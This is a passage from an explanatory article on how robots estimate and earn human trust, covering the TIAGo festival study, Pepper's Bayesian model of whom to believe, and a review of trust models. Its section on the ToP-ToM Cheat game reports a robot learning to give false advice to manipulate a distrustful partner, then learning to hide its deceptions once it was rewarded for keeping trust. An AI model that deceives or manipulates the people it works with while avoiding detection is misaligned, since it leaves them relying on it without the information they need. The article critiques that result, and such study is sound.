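A 2022 field study, *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People's Trust*, did vary how well the robot performed. Rossi, Andriella and colleagues ran it without Cangelosi, with 123 visitors at a fantasy festival in Barcelona. A hidden person controlled the robot, TIAGo. TIAGo first had to guess when a book was published, with hints from a visitor and an actor posing as another visitor. Both knew the date, and the actor always lied. TIAGo either noticed the lie or missed it, and then gave either the right date or a wrong one.

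Visitors later rated TIAGo from 1 to 7 for reliability and for faith, meaning their confidence that it would perform well in situations they had not seen:

| TIAGo's behaviour | Reliability | Faith |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the lie, right date | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Noticed the lie, wrong date | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Missed the lie, right date | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Missed the lie, wrong date | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Noticing the lie raised both ratings, even when TIAGo then got the date wrong. Rossi and colleagues also write that the robot seemed more reliable when it noticed the lie but got the date wrong than when it missed the lie but made no errors. In their own data, however, its average reliability rating was lower in the first case, at 3.8 against 4.5.

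The higher ratings suggest that a display of social insight could lead to overtrust, because it can reduce the effect of a mistake. Some of the extra credit may have been fair, since a robot that recognises false hints should guess better in this game, but it would be unwarranted in tasks where spotting lies doesn't help.

The visitors' decisions do not show that this happened. In the last part of the game, they chose between two dates for another book, and TIAGo told them they were wrong whichever date they picked. About 76% changed their answer, with no significant difference between the four versions. Rossi and colleagues report that 30% switched even though their first answer was right. Visitors therefore deferred too easily to every version, including the one that had missed the lie and got the date wrong. Rossi and colleagues suggest that the robot's novelty and the low stakes may have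 contributed.

Theory of mind raised trust ratings in the Barcelona study without changing how often people switched, while in the Pepper price task it may have increased switching without changing trust ratings. Researchers often use compliance to measure trust, as Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) note in *More Than Trust*, but these results suggest that compliance cannot replace people's own ratings of a robot.

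The gap between 76% in Barcelona and 16% in the Manchester ball experiment could also reflect how sure people were of their own answers. Few people know when a particular book came out, so they have little reason not to defer to a robot, but they are reluctant to doubt what they have seen for themselves. The two experiments differ in many other ways, including the robot, the setting and the wording of the challenge. If this explanation is right, though, people's certainty may matter more than whether the robot appears to understand them.

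## Robots that estimate trust, and the case for calibrated trust

In the price task and the investment game, people decided whether to rely on a robot. A robot that works with people also has to rely on them, and they make mistakes and sometimes mislead it. *Computational Trust in Robotics* (Semeraro, Romeo and colleagues, 2024), a short paper Cangelosi co-wrote, criticizes researchers for often treating robots as "passive receptacles of trust" and argues that robots should estimate trust for themselves and act on the result.

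Artificial trust is a robot's estimate of how trustworthy someone else is, which it needs to decide whether to follow a person's directions. Natural trust is the robot's estimate of how much someone else trusts it, which it needs to predict whether a person will follow its directions.

### Learning whom to believe

In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) tested artificial trust in the robot Pepper using an experiment that psychologists had designed for children. In the original, Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011) showed 90 children aged 3 to 5 a video of one adult advising another about which of two boxes hid a sticker. Some advisers always pointed to the right box and others always to the wrong one. The adviser then advised the child in the same game. Only the 5-year-olds treated helpful and misleading advisers differently.

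Pepper played at a table with two marked positions. Its Bayesian network has four variables, each of which can be "left" or "right":

- where the person believes the sticker is
- where the person points
- where Pepper believes the sticker is
- where Pepper looks

The person's belief affects where they point. Where Pepper looks depends on its own belief and the person's advice. Pepper recognises people by their faces and keeps a separate network for each person.

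In the learning phase, Pepper plays six rounds with each person, and the sticker is in each position three times. Pepper follows the person's advice every time, checks whether the sticker is there and stores the result. It uses the six results to set the network's probabilities. In later rounds, it looks in the position to which the network gives the higher probability.

Suppose someone has misled Pepper in all six rounds and now points left. In the three earlier rounds when they pointed left, the sticker was on the right. The published figures fit a calculation that adds one imaginary round for each position, so that "right" is not treated as certain after only three rounds. Pepper therefore gives a probability of (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8 that the person believes the sticker is on the right.

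Pepper's choice is less certain, because it also depends on Pepper's own belief, and Pepper has not seen the sticker. If Pepper believed the sticker was on the right, the three earlier rounds would again give 0.8 for looking right. Believing it was on the left would give 0.5, because Pepper has no earlier rounds in which the person pointed left and the sticker was there. The average is 0.65, so Pepper looks right.

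Vinanzi and colleagues programmed two versions of the robot, one with a "mature" theory of mind and one with an "immature" one. When the sticker is not where the person pointed, the mature version records that the person believed one thing and indicated another. The immature version records that the person believed what they indicated, so a liar's record looks the same as an honest person's. The mature version followed the helper's advice and did the opposite of what the tricker advised, while the immature version followed the advice of both.

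This matches the pattern in the children, but the researchers had built the difference into the model before testing for it. The model shows that misreading a liar's beliefs would be enough to produce the younger children's mistake. It does not show whether this is why children make it, or how they outgrow it. The children had also watched someone else being misled, while Pepper was misled itself.

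The paper also suggests that the network can tell a trick from an honest mistake. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers told each person to either always help or always mislead. The mature version treats every wrong suggestion as a deception, so it would record a confused person as a liar. That would be a serious fault in a robot that helps people with poor memories.

Patacchiola and Cangelosi introduced the network in a 2016 paper and tested it in simulation. In his thesis, *A developmental model of trust in humanoid robots*, Patacchiola put a Bayesian network into a larger learning system for iCub. One part of the system chose actions, another learned to evaluate them, and the network supplied an internal reward. He used it to repeat an experiment with children. The 2019 study added a way of judging strangers and a complete system for Pepper, including face recognition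 and speech.

### First impressions of strangers

When Pepper meets someone new, it has no record of them, so it builds a first impression from its memories of other people. The program first gives each remembered round an importance score:

importance = |information in the round − average information in that person's rounds| ÷ (time since the round + 1)

A round's information is −log₂ of its probability, so a rare event, such as a lie from someone who is usually honest, scores highly. Every memory also fades with time. The program deletes the least important rounds and makes two or three copies of the most surprising ones. It then draws five rounds and adds a mirror image of each, with the sticker on the other side, so that the robot does not become biased towards left or right. The program uses these ten rounds to set up the stranger's network.

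Vinanzi and colleagues simulated robots that had each met eight people, and scored the robots' first impressions from −1 (complete distrust) to +1 (complete trust). The average score was 0.53 for robots that had met eight helpers, −0.01 for those that had met four helpers and four trickers, and −0.53 for those that had met eight trickers.

They wanted the robot to have a "firm but changeable prejudice", and they compare this with the psychologist Erik Erikson's idea that infants learn from the care they receive whether the world is dependable. This prejudice is calibrated only if new people resemble those the robot already knows. It can also take a long time to correct, because distrust in the model turns into trust only once honest rounds outnumber dishonest ones. A robot that starts with ten remembered lies would need more than ten honest rounds to begin trusting a truthful stranger.

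### Rewarding a robot for being trusted

In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) studied natural trust in the card game Cheat, in which players try to get rid of their cards. An opponent puts cards face down and says what they are, truthfully or not. The robot's partner then decides whether to challenge. If the partner challenges, the cards are turned over, and an opponent who lied takes them back. The robot knows whether the opponent has lied and advises the partner, who does not know that the robot has this information.

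Yu and colleagues used simulated players instead of real people. They recorded 8,000 games between these players, with the robot giving random advice, and then trained several versions of the robot on the records. The simulated partner tends to follow the advice when its trust is high and to do the opposite when its trust is low.

This makes reverse psychology possible. When the partner distrusts the robot, it can say "don't challenge" to make the partner challenge an opponent who cheated, or "challenge" to make the partner hold back against an honest one. Yu and colleagues rewarded a robot only for the team's results, and it learned to do both. However, this would not work on a partner who simply ignores a robot they distrust.

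The partner's trust depends on the robot's record of good and bad advice:

average trust = successes ÷ (successes + failures)

The record changes only when the partner challenges, because otherwise the cards stay face down. If the robot's false advice leads the partner to challenge, the cards reveal that the advice was wrong. If it leads the partner to hold back, nobody finds out and trust stays the same.

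Yu and colleagues warn that trust will collapse when people discover the deception. This is a prediction about real people, because trust falls gradually in the simulation. For example, a partner with 4 successes and 6 failures on record has an average trust of 0.40. Discovering that the robot wrongly advised against a challenge adds 0.8 to the failures, which lowers trust to 4 ÷ 10.8, or 0.37.

To protect trust, they added a bonus to the robot's reward:

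reward = 0.1 × (change in opponent's cards − change in partner's cards) + trust bonus

In ToP-ToM, the bonus equals the robot's estimate of its partner's trust when that estimate is below 0.5, and is zero when it is above 0.5. One passage in the paper gives this condition the other way round, but the equation and the discussion of the results agree on it. For comparison, another version of the robot received the bonus at every level of trust. The researchers counted how often each version successfully used reverse psychology:

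| What the reward included | Opponent cheated, so the cards exposed the false advice | Opponent was honest, so the false advice stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Team results only | 3,484 | 454 |
| Team results and trust at every level | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Team results and trust only when low (ToP-ToM) | 192 | 1,468 |

ToP-ToM cut exposed deceptions by about 94%, but hidden ones more than tripled, so the reward discouraged getting caught much more than it discouraged deception. Yu and colleagues consider this the best policy because it helps the team without damaging trust. But the partner keeps trusting the robot only because they lack information that would change their trust, which is the opposite of calibration.

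A more basic problem is that the bonus grows as trust approaches 0.5 and then disappears, so the robot can earn more reward by keeping its partner slightly distrustful than by gaining their trust. The results are consistent with this. ToP-ToM led the partner to the right decision 42% of the time when trust was low, 72% when it was high and 63% overall, which implies that trust was low in about 30% of rounds. The same calculation gives about 12% for the robot that received the bonus at every level of trust. Random advice led to the right decision 61% of the time, so ToP-ToM was barely better overall, even though the robot always knew the answer.

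A more direct solution would be to penalise the robot whenever it gives advice it knows to be false. An honest robot would lose some rounds when its partner ignored it. But if it advised against a challenge and the partner challenged anyway, the partner would see from the cards that the robot had been right, and trust would rise for a good reason.

Another Manchester study supports the view that estimating what someone thinks is not enough. According to the University of Manchester's *Trusting me, trusting you* (2026), researchers paired robots with different needs, and neither robot could see the other's needs. The robots cooperated best when at least one of them was willing to put its partner's needs first.

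### How researchers test trust models

The 2026 review by Vinanzi and colleagues found that little of this research has involved real people working with real robots. The reviewers started with 1,916 database entries for papers published from 2013 to 2023. They removed duplicates, earlier reviews and early-access papers, which left 1,429, then checked titles and abstracts, which left 438. They kept 101 papers that proposed a mathematical model of trust and tested it in an experiment.

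Of the 101, about half model only natural trust, 40 model only artificial trust and ten model both. Most use fixed formulas, often a weighted sum of factors such as speed and success rate, and 28 use only probabilistic models like Pepper's. When a robot estimates how far to trust a person, the most common input is how well that person performs the task.

Researchers tested their models only in simulation in 55 of the 101 papers, and only with physical robots in 30. Most compared their system with and without the trust model, and only two papers include a comparison with other published methods. This makes it hard to say which models work best. It is also unclear how often the models improve calibration, since a team can finish a task faster without anyone's trust becoming more accurate. The review cites a 2020 study by Chen and colleagues in which greater trust could reduce a team's performance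 when the robot made mistakes.

Vinanzi and colleagues use the example of setting a table to show what artificial trust could do. If a robot learns that someone often drops dishes, it might offer to carry them and suggest that the person bring the cutlery. Trust estimates for each task are more useful than a single score for the whole person, because someone who drops plates can still be reliable with forks. But the robot could also undertrust the person and, after a few accidents, take over a job that they can do and want to keep doing.

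The review also suggests that a robot caring for older people could use trust estimates to help judge when they need assistance, but current technology limits this. According to The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), care technology is best at monitoring and prompting, such as detecting a fall and alerting someone. Systems that read emotions from faces perform worst on older faces, so trust estimates based on facial expressions would be least reliable for them.

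The reviewers recommend more tests outside the laboratory, shared data and code, and common benchmarks. They also want people to know when a robot is evaluating them and to be able to challenge its conclusions. Users should help decide which errors count. This could prevent the robot in the table example from treating one broken plate as a sign of incompetence. The reviewers leave open whether a robot should refuse an order from someone it distrusts or only advise against it.

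The review's scope limits its conclusions about calibration. The reviewers left out research on explainable AI and trustworthy systems because it mostly studies what makes people trust a system and how they respond to explanations. This is reasonable for a review of mathematical models, but it excludes much of the work on how people decide when to rely on a machine. The search also ended in 2023, so it missed later work on robots that use large language models. The reviewers consider these models promising for conversation, but recommend using them as one part of a trust system because the models have no grounded representation of beliefs or intentions.

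### Cangelosi's public case

In Sean Riley's *The Psychology of Trust*, a May 2022 episode of the podcast *Living With AI*, Cangelosi argued that designers should not aim for a perfect machine. Safety is important, he said, but a robot should be able to fail and recover as people do. He thought people might be more sympathetic to a robot that makes mistakes, because they can understand its behaviour. He also thought that correcting a mistake shows competence.

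He was responding to a study that another guest, Pepita Barnard of the University of Nottingham, had just described. People sorted laundry with a robot that steadily improved, one that made errors it could not fix, or one that made the same errors but could correct them when told how. They tended to prefer the robot that could correct itself. The evidence was preliminary, since the team was still analysing the data and each person had met only one version. The study also used a human actor in mirrored glasses in place of a real robot.

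Cangelosi came closest to describing calibration when he called trust "a continuous adjustment". He said that people start from someone's reputation and then adapt to the context, the other's behaviour and the results. Barnard, rather than Cangelosi, spoke of calibrating trust. She suggested that a robot should signal when it is unsure what to do, so that people can adjust their expectations. She also suggested that people may overtrust Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

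Cangelosi recommended giving robots some human features, such as eyes, without making them look like people. He cited the price task as evidence that social gaze strongly affects trust, although in the published experiments gaze helped only the humanlike robots. The task also cannot show whether eyes would make people's trust more accurate.

Riley also asked whether enough data would give a machine theory of mind. Cangelosi answered "yes but not the right way". He accepted that deep learning could find patterns related to trust, but he wanted robots to learn in stages, starting with reading people's intentions from their gaze and behaviour. He expected complex conversation to come later. Large language models have since learned to converse fluently without those stages, although his argument was about robots that connect words to physical experience.

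The 2026 University of Manchester article, which does not quote Cangelosi, describes a finding that complicates his case for robots that fail and recover. People often trust a robot that fails but acknowledges its mistake in a humanlike way more than an accurate robot that ignores social cues. If they then rely more on the robot that fails, the acknowledgement has made their trust less accurate. An acknowledgement improves calibration when people learn from it what the robot cannot do. A home robot that mixes up pill boxes, for example, should say which boxes it is unsure about, so that someone checks the labels.
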